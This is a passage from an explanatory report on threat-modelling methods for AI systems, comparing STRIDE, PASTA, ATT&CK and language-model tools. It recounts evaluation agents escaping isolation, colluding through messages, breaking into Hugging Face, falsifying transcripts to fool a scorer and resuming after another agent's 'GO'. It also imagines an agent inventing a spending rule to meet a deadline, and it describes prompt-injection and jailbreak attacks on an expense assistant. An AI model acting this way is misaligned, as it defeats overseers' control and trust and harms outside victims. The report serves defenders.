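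A safer test for discarding an entry is therefore whether a plausible attacker has the access the attack requires, and whether he has an easier way to get what he wants. Whether anyone has already carried out the attack is a poor test. White-box attacks, for example, assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, and no claimant knows that much about the expense assistant's model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study these attacks mainly to test defences against the worst case.

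According to the 2025 edition, recent black-box techniques for misleading a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An employee who filed hundreds of test claims through the claims page would attract attention. But if the provider sells public access to the same model, he can open his own account, guess roughly what instructions the company uses, and test receipts there until one works, so that the company would see only the finished receipt.

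## Two tests of 2026, AI-assisted attackers and AI agents that attacked

A claimant who tests receipts on his own account is using a language model to prepare an attack. Anthropic often catches people misusing its Claude models in similar ways, and in June 2026 it published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without anyone telling them to. Anthropic's data weakens the usual assumption that an attacker's skill limits what he can do, and the OpenAI incident contradicts the assumption that an attacker is a person.

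### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but Guru and colleagues included only those whose activity they knew in enough detail to describe in ATT&CK's terms. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

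Each account also received a risk score out of 100, using a scale that Anthropic devised. Guru and colleagues give it three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent was, how skilled he was, and how he tried to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and whether he used a chat window, a programming interface or a coding agent |
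| Impact | 0–30 | The harm that resulted or could have resulted |

Anthropic adds the parts of its score, whereas PASTA's formula multiplies its factors. If someone used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim, multiplying by zero impact would make the score zero, and Anthropic would overlook the account. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a company can't multiply it by a possible loss to decide what a defence is worth.

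### Why the number of techniques says little

Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI for tasks such as writing malware, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Only 54 used it to move laterally through a network they had broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

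Weak and strong attackers used similar numbers of techniques. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²). The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so an analyst who watched only that figure would have missed the rise in risk.

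The likely explanation is that attackers no longer need to know a technique themselves to use it. Someone who wanted to steal passwords from a computer's memory once had to learn how, or find a tool and work out how to use it. If he can ask a model to do it, a long list of techniques shows what he asked for but is much weaker evidence of what he knows.

The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a state-sponsored espionage group that it disrupted in 2025. The group scored the full 100 although it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002's operators had built software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out successive stages of an attack and choose what to try next. People still set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data.

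Guru and colleagues' data shows that the number of techniques used in an operation is now a poor guide to how well-resourced it is. They suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no figures from that time to support this.

A team using PASTA should still reconsider any probability that depends on the attacker's skill. The attack tree for the expense assistant gave an employee a 5% chance of getting into the policy documents. Suppose the team chose that figure because few employees would know how to do it. If help from a model raised the chance to 30%, changing the spending rules would work 27% of the time (0.30 × 0.90), almost as often as hiding instructions in a receipt.

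### How far to trust the figures

The study covers only people who used Claude and got caught, so it leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or hid their purpose well enough. Selecting accounts with plenty of detail probably also favoured people who asked for a lot of help. The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

The risk scores are harder to judge, because Anthropic designed them and Claude itself graded the attackers' skill. Some of the results also partly follow from how the scale awards points. An attacker who is active inside a victim's network is likely to earn more impact points than one who is still writing malware, so it isn't surprising that lateral movement was associated with high scores. Guru and colleagues tested whether the skill grades explained the results by removing skill from the score, and the ranking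 of accounts barely changed. Repeating the check with impact removed would be more informative.

The comparison of skill with number of techniques is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the total score. But it still depends on Claude's grades, and if those were unreliable, the real difference between skilled and unskilled attackers could be larger than four techniques.

### What ATT&CK has no entry for

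Guru and colleagues matched all their observations to ATT&CK, but they argue that it omits what made GTG-1002 dangerous. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, decides in real time where to go next, or carries out commands without human involvement. They propose new categories that would span the existing tactics.

There is a good case for recording orchestration somewhere, because two attacks can use the same techniques even if a person spent three weeks on one and an agent finished the other overnight, and a defender needs to know which to prepare for. Whether orchestration should be a technique is less clear. A login with a stolen key may look the same in the victim's records whether a person or a model chose to make it. Anthropic can tell the difference because it has the attacker's conversations with Claude, but most defenders would have to guess from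 the speed of the attack. MITRE could instead record orchestration in its descriptions of groups and campaigns, where the evidence often comes from a later investigation.

Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the matter with MITRE. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". In its summary of the release, MITRE doesn't connect these techniques with Anthropic's proposal or mention orchestration, so it is too early to say that MITRE has filled the gap.

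Anyone who repeats the study will also have to reclassify some of the data, because MITRE had already split defence evasion into two tactics by the time Anthropic published. Defence evasion was the most common tactic, appearing in 84% of the accounts.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

GTG-1002 still had human operators, but nobody directed the attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

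In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments and switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

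The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13. They also gained access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

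OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

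The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the dates they could cover and agreed the seven questions with them. It could also remove non-public information from the published version, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The overall account is probably sound, since it draws on the messages and recorded reasoning of the agents under investigation, but the counts are approximate.

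### Human mistakes without a human attacker

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That description is fair, but people made the attack possible. Some of the 898 ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and were more likely to try something outside the rules the longer they worked.

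OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, after a security alert, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* disputes OpenAI's account of what security leaders should learn from the incident. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, says the incident could be classed as a human failing because OpenAI had not fully established the task's boundaries and acceptable methods. Both criticisms can hold even though there was no human attacker, and both are reminders that finding a threat isn't enough. OpenAI had already considered that agents might misbehave, since it built its test environment to limit what they could reach, but its staff still let the test continue after an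 alert.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' aims are hard to establish, even though investigators could read much of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, OpenAI also named looking up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues, however, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

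According to the investigators, the agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked another company to look for information that would help them get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One stopped for that reason, then resumed after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. Since agents running the same model could either join the attack or refuse, a team can't rely on a model just because it behaved well in a few tests.

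### When the attacker is part of the system

In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attack routes that a team would miss if it assessed each weakness separately. OpenAI and the outside investigators did not set out to test threat-modelling instruments, so how well each instrument would have performed can only be inferred.

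**STRIDE** handles the effects well. All six of its categories fit something the agents did during the incident or in the weeks before it:

| Category | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users |
| Tampering | Changed the configuration of an internal OpenAI service |
| Repudiation | Made some transcripts show different commands from the ones they had run |
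| Information disclosure | Copied private code from Hugging Face |
| Denial of service | Overloaded an internal OpenAI service until it stopped working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gained administrator powers |

None of this requires a human attacker or a motive, so Kohnfelder and Garg's decision to include threats that are not malicious is an advantage here. But STRIDE-per-element directs attention to what could happen *to* each part of the diagram. Under spoofing, a team would naturally ask whether somebody could impersonate the expense assistant's agent program, but it also has to ask whether the program could impersonate somebody else.

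A second difficulty is that the diagram normally shows only the data flows the designers intended. OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, so a diagram of its design would have had no arrow between them. A team can partly correct for this by treating any service that several agents can write to and read from as a possible channel between them.

**PASTA** is harder to apply here, because its fourth stage requires analysts to identify who would attack and why, and an agent lacks motives such as debt or a grudge against an employer. Trend Micro, a security company, compares an agent that goes off course to an insider threat, and a hijacked agent to a compromised account. The insider comparison is a useful start, since both already have access. But an employee who can't finish a task will usually tell a manager, while an agent may not, and an agent may also be able to enlist several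 hundred copies of itself.

The team could replace the conventional motive with a description of what the agent's task rewards, what the agent might do if the task were impossible, and what it could reach. Suppose the company gives the expense assistant's model direct control of its tools and tells it to settle every claim within a day. If an honest claim fits none of the spending rules, the agent might add a rule that covers it, which would meet the deadline but leave a false rule in place for later claims. Nobody intended to steal anything, so a profile of dishonest employees wouldn't lead the team to this threat.

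The number of agents also matters, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each run had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading an agent to attack an outside system, the chance of at least one attack in 20,000 runs would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). OpenAI's runs weren't independent, because the agents shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of others.

Another gap in PASTA's first stage is that it covers the impact of a compromise on the business, while much of the harm here fell on Hugging Face. A team should include losses to outsiders in the impact analysis even if the company is unlikely to have to pay for them.

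The **asset-centred method** from Intel avoids the question of motive more neatly because it starts from what each attacker could do to each asset. A team could list the agent as an attacker and record its capabilities. The researchers' advice to keep a separate record for attackers who might cooperate would also apply to a group of agents, but somebody would first have to suspect that the agents could cooperate.

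**ATT&CK** works reasonably well for describing the attack afterwards. Deepwatch, another security company, recorded the attacker as "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" and used ATT&CK and ATLAS to classify its actions. A tactic such as lateral movement describes only the attacker's immediate aim, so it applies whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

Aims become a problem when a classification depends on them. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE divided defence evasion according to the attacker's intent. "Stealth" means hiding from working defences, while "defense impairment" includes changing or deleting logs. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some falsified commands or results. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated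 scorer, but a defender would reasonably file the falsification under one of those two tactics and conclude that the attacker was hiding from the security team.

That mistake wouldn't matter much for detection, since a defender should investigate falsified records in either case, but it could matter for predicting what the attacker will do next. A thief who broke into Hugging Face might have kept looking for something to sell. But the agents' activity there fell sharply, partly because many runs had ended and partly because they had found little that would help them with the scorer.

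ATLAS doesn't fit much better. It includes a technique in which an attacker takes over a victim's AI agent, but nobody had taken over these agents. OWASP's list for agents, published seven months before the incident, comes closest to naming the threat, because its seventh item concerns communication between agents and its tenth is "rogue agents". A team that asked how its own agents could go rogue together would have been considering the right problem, but it couldn't have worked out from those two headings alone which shared service to worry about.

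### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI says it has strengthened the isolation of its test environments and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. If the monitoring produces a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with the incident in mind, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different kind of attack.

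Anthropic is developing ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't yet record, including attacks in which an agent carries out many steps by itself. These methods would help Anthropic find users who behave this way, but another company's security team couldn't apply them without similar access to the attacker's conversations.

OpenAI is also training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible. A company that uses a model but doesn't train it can design its own system to make stopping easier. The expense assistant can already stop safely by flagging a claim for a person to review. If the company later sets a target for how many claims the assistant should settle, flagging a difficult claim shouldn't count as failure.

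## Experiments and field studies on what each kind finds

Researchers have measured which threats people find in ordinary software with some of the instruments, mostly by giving several teams the same system and checking the threats they list. Far more of these studies cover STRIDE than any other instrument.

### Productivity, precision and recall

Researchers use three main measures. *Productivity* is the number of valid threats a team finds per hour. *Precision* is the share of the threats the team lists that are valid. *Recall* is the share of the threats on a reference list that the team finds.

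Suppose a team spends five hours on the expense assistant and lists 12 threats. Reviewers accept nine of them and reject three, perhaps because the team wrote only "someone could hack the log". All nine accepted threats are on a reference list of 25 drawn up by experts.

- Productivity: 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 valid threats per hour
- Precision: 9 ÷ 12 = 75%
- Recall: 9 ÷ 25 = 36%

No single measure is enough, because a team that listed the password-only login and nothing else would have perfect precision but a recall of 4%. All three measures also count every threat equally, so the recall of 36% doesn't show whether that team found the grandmother story.

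### How much students miss with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) tested STRIDE-per-element on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. At the time, Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system that a newspaper publisher uses to produce and sell digital editions. The system had no login controls, logging or encryption. The teams started in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish at home.

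The students found an average of 1.8 valid threats per hour, or 0.9 if the time they spent writing them up is included. Of the threats they listed, 81% were correct (precision), but they found only 36% of those they could have found (recall).

The best team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, and the weakest found 8 of 60. Excluding the best team, average recall was about 29%. Neither the size of a team's diagram nor the hours it worked predicted how many valid threats it found.

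The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that found threat elicitation harder tended to find more valid threats, possibly because they understood the task better. So a company has reason to be wary when a team says the analysis went smoothly.

The low recall is more surprising because the researchers took their reference list from Microsoft's published threat trees, which the students had in front of them. The students only had to notice which entries applied. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the students, since the trees have 16 for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. Beginners did much better in the Zürich test of ThreatFinderAI, where the software had already selected entries that matched their diagram. The two tests are too different to compare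 directly, but they suggest that beginners benefit more from a catalogue if something narrows it down first.

Dhillon's alternative to STRIDE, developed inside his own organisation, uses a catalogue in a similar way. The catalogue lists 35 patterns to look for in a data flow diagram, each linked to particular threats. Based on 30 industrial projects, he reported that the method found threats as effectively as STRIDE in less time, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that his evidence is anecdotal.

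The reviewers counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the trees, which are older than language models. This rule would cause a problem with AI systems. If a team analysing the expense assistant had thought of the grandmother story, the reviewers might have marked it as an error.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the publishing system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements and they worked for about 74 hours, compared with 14 elements and 25 hours before. Precision was 76% and recall was 31%. With four teams and only one reviewer, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a longer analysis is more complete.

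The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that the system would check who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. This improvement is useful, but recall doesn't measure it. No team made a second attempt without STRIDE, however, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the problem twice.

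### Element or interaction?

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested whether students do better with STRIDE-per-element or STRIDE-per-interaction. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs. In both studies, students analysed a remote home-monitoring system.

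STRIDE-per-element had slightly better precision and productivity in the original experiment, and STRIDE-per-interaction had slightly better results in the replication. None of these differences was statistically significant. Recall did differ significantly in the original experiment, but the replication didn't measure it.

Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, which they defined as being within 0.5 valid threats per hour and five percentage points of precision. The test did not establish equivalence, but the 22 teams were too few and their results too variable to settle the question either way, so Mbaka and Tuma went too far in concluding that the variants were not equivalent. One team listed 70 threats, and the 63 invalid ones made up nearly half of all the invalid threats in its group.

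A team can therefore reasonably choose the variant it prefers. These beginners did no worse with STRIDE-per-interaction and liked it more, although Shostack's textbook describes it as too complex to use without a reference chart.

Research by Labunets and colleagues also shows the risk of relying on one experiment. They found that people identified threats better with a visual method of risk assessment than with a written one, but when they repeated the experiment, they found the two methods equivalent.

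### Starting with the most serious risks

A long list of valid threats is of limited use if most of them are unimportant. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which the team decides what most needs protecting before looking for threats. The team marks each important asset on the diagram, follows it from start to finish, and skips the STRIDE categories that don't threaten its most important security properties.

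For the expense assistant, a team might decide that the integrity of payment orders matters most. It would then follow a claim from the web page to the payment service and not check whether outsiders could read the spending rules. But a wrong early decision can remove a whole group of threats from the analysis. If the team rated the confidentiality of receipts as unimportant, it would miss the medical details that reach the model's provider.

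The study took place at two vehicle-industry companies. In each, two teams analysed the same system, one using STRIDE and the other eSTRIDE. One company makes trucks, and its participants had experience of threat analysis. The other develops and tests self-driving technology, and its participants had no such experience.

| Company | Method | Time | Valid threats | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
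| Trucks | STRIDE | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 |
| Trucks | eSTRIDE | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 |
| Self-driving | STRIDE | 7 h | 40 | 6 |
| Self-driving | eSTRIDE | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, although overall productivity was about the same. The truck company's eSTRIDE team worked longer, but it also found more high-priority threats per hour, about 1.5 compared with the other team's 1.0. It did not find them sooner, because it spent most of the first session preparing the diagram.

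This is encouraging evidence for assessing risk first, but each company had only one team per method, so the members' ability could explain much of the difference. Tuma and colleagues had also invented eSTRIDE, and they decided which threats were high-priority, checking the less clear cases with the companies. At the self-driving company, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team missed.

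The overlap between the teams' lists allows a rough estimate of recall, which the study didn't measure. Multiplying the two teams' counts of valid threats and dividing by the number they had in common estimates the total, just as biologists estimate an animal population from two catches. At the truck company, the teams had six valid threats in common, which gives a total of 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26, so each team found about half. At the other company, they had 14 in common, which gives about 91, so the STRIDE team found 44% and the eSTRIDE team 35%. The calculation assumes that the teams searched independently and that all threats were equally easy to find, which isn't quite true. Even so, it suggests that professionals also miss many threats, and that a second team would add many to the first team's list.

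The experienced participants were much better at judging how serious a threat was. The truck company's STRIDE team gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, compared with 32% for the inexperienced team, which tended to rate threats too highly. The threats beginners list may therefore be more useful than the priorities they assign.

### The same instrument, very different scores

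The published precision of STRIDE ranges from 40% to 81%.

| Study | Participants using STRIDE | Precision | Valid threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | 81% | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students | 76% | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | Students, out of 110 in both groups | 62% | 4.4 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | Students, out of 110 in both groups | 58% | 3.3 |
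| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | Students, out of 45 in both groups | 40% | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | Students, out of 45 in both groups | 43% | 3.6 |
| Tuma and colleagues, trucks | 3 experienced employees | 44% | 3.0 |
| Tuma and colleagues, self-driving | 3 inexperienced employees | 77% | 5.7 |

The truck company's STRIDE team, three experienced employees, scored lower than a class of students mostly because of a marking rule, so the scores don't show that the employees did worse. The team wrote some threats very briefly, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." When Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) first published the company's results, they left 15 such entries out of the calculation, which gave a precision of 100%. In the 2021 version, they counted the same entries as invalid, and precision fell to 44%.

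The studies also measure productivity differently. Scandariato and colleagues leave out the time spent writing up threats, while the other studies count the whole task. The table therefore does not show who used STRIDE best, and a precision figure means little unless the researchers explain how they treated vague entries.

### STRIDE against cards and imagined attackers

In a study of more than 250 people, ranging from beginners to professionals, the Software Engineering Institute compared three elicitation aids: Security Cards, Persona non Grata and a light version of STRIDE. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) summarises the results.

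Security Cards prompt a team to think about an attack's effect on people and about the attacker's motives, resources and methods. With Persona non Grata, the team invents an attacker with a motive, goals and skills, and works out how he would misuse the system. Mead's example is Mike, an embittered contractor who releases sewage after a town refuses to hire him. He is modelled on a man who did this in Queensland in 2000.

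Each team used one aid on either an aircraft-maintenance app or a drone, then a different aid on the other system. The researchers compared the types of threat the teams reported with those that professionals had identified.

Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but the results varied substantially between teams. STRIDE's results also varied greatly. Teams using Persona non Grata found a narrower range but were more likely to find the same threats as each other. Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods.

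The choice therefore depends partly on how many teams will do the work. A company with several teams may prefer the wider range from Security Cards, since one team can find threats that another misses, while a company with one team may prefer the more predictable results of Persona non Grata. However, Persona non Grata depends on human motives, as PASTA's attacker profiles do, so it would be little help in foreseeing the Hugging Face attack.

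With some of the aids, teams also reported many types of threat that weren't on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these may have been false alarms or merely unusual. A valid threat that the professionals had missed would look the same in the results as a false alarm. This matters most for Security Cards, because their designers wanted to encourage unusual ideas.

An earlier experiment by Opdahl and Sindre had a similar weakness, because it didn't check whether the threats its 63 students found were correct. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system.

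### What practitioners report

Experiments last a few hours or days, so they can't show whether a company would keep using an instrument or become safer because of it. Field studies are better suited to those questions, though they rarely have a comparison group.

In a field study in New York, published in 2018, Stevens and colleagues introduced threat modelling to an organisation that hadn't used it before. They taught 25 practitioners Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy that, like eSTRIDE, puts risk first. According to Mbaka and Tuma, the practitioners' results were very accurate, as in other studies of experts. This kind of accuracy is similar to precision, so a high figure doesn't show what the practitioners missed. A case study of one method also can't show that STRIDE or a good checklist would have done worse.

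Bernsmed and Jaatun interviewed people in four Norwegian organisations that develop software in short cycles. The interviewees valued STRIDE despite the work it took, but said that developers lacked the expertise and that a systematic analysis didn't suit their way of working. Cruzes and colleagues followed five projects in one company and recorded 21 difficulties with Microsoft's approach. Both studies support the case for lightweight lists such as PHANTOM-B, but neither shows that a team would find as many threats with a shorter list.

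Experience seems to affect both which threats people think of and how they rank them. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, observe that experts cover the STRIDE categories fairly evenly, whereas beginners focus on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. In the replication, students found few valid threats of repudiation or elevation of privilege. The gap in elevation of privilege matters for the expense assistant because the grandmother story fits best in that category.

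### Language models that do the threat modelling

Threat modelling takes skilled people a lot of time, so some researchers have tried using language models to do it. The results are hard to compare with human results because the researchers scored the models differently.

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that combines a language model with STRIDE, ATT&CK and current vulnerability reports. He collected 243 threats that experts had written for 15 case studies, then ran the tool 30 times on each, which produced 8,100 threats. Software scored how similar the two sets were in meaning, where 1 means identical and roughly 0 means unrelated.

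The average similarity was 0.51, below the 0.7 that Grofsky had set as the threshold for a good match. A low average is partly to be expected, because he made 21,870 comparisons, or 90 for each expert threat, and most pairs would describe different threats even if the tool worked perfectly.

His main test was much easier to pass. Each run produced 18 threats and passed if at least one scored 0.7 or higher, which about 88% of runs did. A run could therefore pass even if its other 17 threats resembled nothing the experts had written. Some of those 17 might also be real threats that the experts overlooked, so the test measures neither precision nor recall. Two threats can also be worded similarly but need different defences. For example, "a claimant changes the amount before approval" and "a claimant changes the amount after approval" would probably score as a close match.

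Grofsky also reports that the tool mapped 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, assessed whether each of their own tool's mappings was defensible and got a much lower figure. Their tool, built at Amazon Web Services, reads an application's source code, writes threats, expands each into an attack tree, and matches the steps to techniques in ATT&CK or a similar catalogue.

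They tested it on seven sample applications, including one that uses generative AI. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the results on 16 criteria, and another model could lower the scores but not raise them. Human experts also reviewed the output.

| What the tool produced | Score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Threats, attack trees and defences | 0.63–0.68 |
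| Matches to known techniques | 0.29 |

The weak point was a separate, smaller model that matched steps to techniques by similarity of meaning. When the researchers instead had the main language model do the whole job in a single request, the matching score rose to 0.63. The full tool covered more threats, but the single request produced individual items of equal or better quality. More than a third of the single request's matches were still not defensible. A security team should check such a match before acting on it, because a wrong technique could lead the team to watch for the wrong traces in its logs.

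The panel's members mostly agreed, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but they could still be wrong because language models can share blind spots. Scoring the tool's output also cannot reveal every threat the tool missed. Leo and colleagues don't claim that the output is ready to use without expert review.

Neither study gave people and a tool the same system and scored both by the same rules, so the studies can't show whether a language model would miss more than the students did. Models have also improved quickly, and a current one might do better than the one Grofsky used.

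### From newspapers and trucks to AI agents

Most systems in these studies were conventional. The evidence on AI systems comes mainly from small trials, such as the Zürich test and the comparison in *Emerging Challenges*. Leo and colleagues add one generative AI application, where techniques were matched as poorly as in the other six applications. None of these trials measured precision and recall for PHANTOM-B, the OWASP lists, PASTA, MAESTRO or ATLAS with several teams working on the same AI system.

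Some of the older findings probably also apply to systems that include a language model. Teams missed threats partly because there were so many to consider, and a language model adds more. The large differences between teams should also persist, because they seem to come more from the people than from the system being analysed.

The use of students may matter less here than it would for ordinary software. An engineer with 20 years' experience of web security may be a beginner at attacks on language models, and so might overlook the grandmother story as a student would. But the engineer would probably be better than a student at judging what a false payment could lead to.

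Precision is harder to carry over to AI systems. Reviewers can decide from a design whether an unencrypted connection exposes data, but not whether a particular story would work on the expense assistant's model. A test might show that the story works once in 20 attempts. Reviewers would then need a rule for whether the threat counts as valid, and a stricter rule would lower every team's precision.

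The reference list of threats would be the greatest difficulty. Experts drawing one up for OpenAI's test environment in early 2026 might well have left out agents that secretly cooperate to attack another company, and a team could then have scored 100% for recall without thinking of that threat.

Researchers could partly avoid this by basing the list on successful attacks. For example, several teams could analyse the expense assistant with STRIDE and several others with PHANTOM-B, while professional testers spent a week trying to get false claims paid. The researchers could then count how many successful attacks each team had predicted. The testers would miss some attacks too, but there would be no dispute about whether the listed ones were real.

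## Choosing and combining instruments for a given AI system

Until someone runs such an experiment, a team has to choose its instruments by what each one needs, what it produces and how long it takes. In the last column of this table, 1 means "What are we working on?", 2 "What can go wrong?", 3 "What are we going to do about it?" and 4 "Did we do a good job?"

| Instrument | Takes in | Puts out | Who can use it | Time | How it ages | Questions |
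|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Data flow diagram | Threats to each part | Engineers with some training | About 4–7 hours at two companies | Slowly, because effects change less than attacks | 2 |
| PHANTOM-B | Diagram with the model marked | Threats from using the model | Most engineers | Under an hour | With the system designs of 2026 | 2 |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Description of the system | Risks that apply, with defences | Developers | No published figure | By edition, which can renumber the items | 2, 3 |
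| PASTA | Business goals, diagrams and logs | Costed risks and chosen defences | Managers, engineers and testers together | 41–44 hours plus 5 days | The stages last, but test results expire when the model changes | 1, 2, 3 |
| MAESTRO | Architecture of an agent system | Threats by layer, with defences | People who know how agents work | From 30 minutes | Its threat lists date, and version 2 changes the layers | 1, 2, 3 |
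| Intel's asset-centred method | Assets and attackers' capabilities | Known attacks that are in scope | Security staff, with help from AI specialists | No published figure | Well, because the team can check a new attack against its old record | 1, 2 |
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | A threat or an incident | Named techniques and past cases | Security analysts | No published figure | New releases keep them current, but some attacks arrive late | 2, some of 3 |
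| NIST taxonomy | Type of system and attacker | Numbered attacks and defences | Evaluators and people who train models | No published figure | By edition | 2, 3 |
| BIML analysis | A language model and how people made it | The relevant ones among 81 risks | Mainly people who train models | No published figure | Dates from January 2024 | 2 |

The times are only a rough guide. Shostack estimated the PHANTOM-B time himself, the PASTA time includes developing the defences, and the STRIDE time comes from one team at each company. Shostack also acknowledges that how companies deployed language models in 2026 deeply influenced PHANTOM-B, so it may need new prompts as the companies' systems change.

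Question 4 is missing from every row. STRIDE-per-element ends with a check that each threat has a response, and PASTA's testers try the attacks, but neither step shows what the team overlooked. A low-effort way to find out is to have two colleagues analyse the same part of the system separately and see how far their lists overlap.

### What each kind found on the expense assistant

Several instruments revealed the threat of a hidden instruction on a receipt, some much more directly than others. Each kind of instrument also revealed at least one threat that the others didn't.

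| Kind | Threat | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation aid | The model copies web code from a receipt into its reasons, and the code runs in the reviewer's browser | OWASP's item on improper output handling |
| Multi-stage method | An employee learns that someone reviews claims above €300, and files several for €290 | PASTA's last stage, in which the team chooses a defence and works out what risk remains |
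| Knowledge base | If the agent program could look up room prices, a claimant could build a website for an imaginary hotel that tricks it into clicking or running something | The clickbait technique in ATLAS |
| Analytical taxonomy | Machine-written travel pages teach a later model that €400 is normal for a small-town hotel, so it approves inflated claims | BIML's entry on recursive pollution |

A well-informed team could have found any of these threats with STRIDE alone, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the threats come from different sources: the model's output, the company's own defence, other people's attacks and the way the model was made. A team with time for two instruments will therefore probably gain more from two different kinds than from two similar lists.

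### A combined procedure

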